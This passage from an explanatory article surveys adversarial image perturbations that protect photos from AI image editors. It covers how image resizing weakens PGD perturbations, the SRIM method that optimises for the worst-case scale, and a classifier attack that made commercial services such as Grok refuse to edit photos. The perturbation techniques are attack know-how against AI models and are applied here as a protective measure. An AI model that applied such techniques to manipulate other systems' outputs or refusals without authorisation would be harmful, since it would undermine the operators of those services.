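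The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TDAE), recommends that future studies state how the surrogate and target models are related. A result on a target that shares components with the surrogate should count as weaker evidence than a result on an independent system. The survey also lists DORMANT, an attack on pose-driven animation that was tested on six commercial services. It treats the result as evidence about those services, not as proof of lasting protection.

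### Lost in resizing

A perturbation can also fail on another editor because of how that editor resizes images, regardless of its networks. Phone photos often have more than 10 megapixels, and editors first shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels, according to Guo and colleagues. Shrinking averages away fine patterns but preserves coarse ones.

PGD tends to produce patterns close to random noise, with much of their strength in fine detail. Shrinking a photo's sides by a factor $s$ leaves only about $1/s^2$ of such a pattern's energy. Guo and colleagues computed perturbations on full-size 2-megapixel photos and edited the photos with FLUX.2 Klein. The LPIPS between edits of the clean and perturbed photos was 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at half size and 0.044 at a third. They used the same encoder each time, so resizing alone removed most of the effect.

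Making the perturbation for a smaller copy and enlarging it helps only near that size. The usual remedy is to average the attack over many random sizes, but this can neglect the extremes. Their method, SRIM, looks for the perturbation that does best at its worst size:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{s}\ D_s(\delta)$$

Here $D_s$ is the relative shift of the latent after the photo is shrunk by a factor of $s$. At each step, SRIM favours the sizes at which the perturbation is currently weakest. When the same objective was averaged over sizes instead, the LPIPS on FLUX.2 Klein was at least 0.473 for factors up to 6 but fell to 0.382 at a factor of 8. On the FLUX.2 editors, SRIM's worst-case effect was 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the strongest published method.

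Their measurements also show a limit of encoder attacks. When they added noise of different frequencies, the latent moved most for fairly coarse patterns, at about a fifth of the highest frequency, while the finished edit changed most for the very coarsest. So the pattern that disturbs the encoder most is not always the one that changes the edit most, even when surrogate and target are the same model.

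Resizing may explain part of the generator attacks' failure on GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok, but probably not all of it. The test photos were about one megapixel at most, so the services may have shrunk them only a little or not at all. The classifier attack had an advantage here because it worked on both a shrunken copy of the whole photo and full-size crops. At a budget of 8/255, leaving out the crops reduced Grok's refusals from 75% to 17%.
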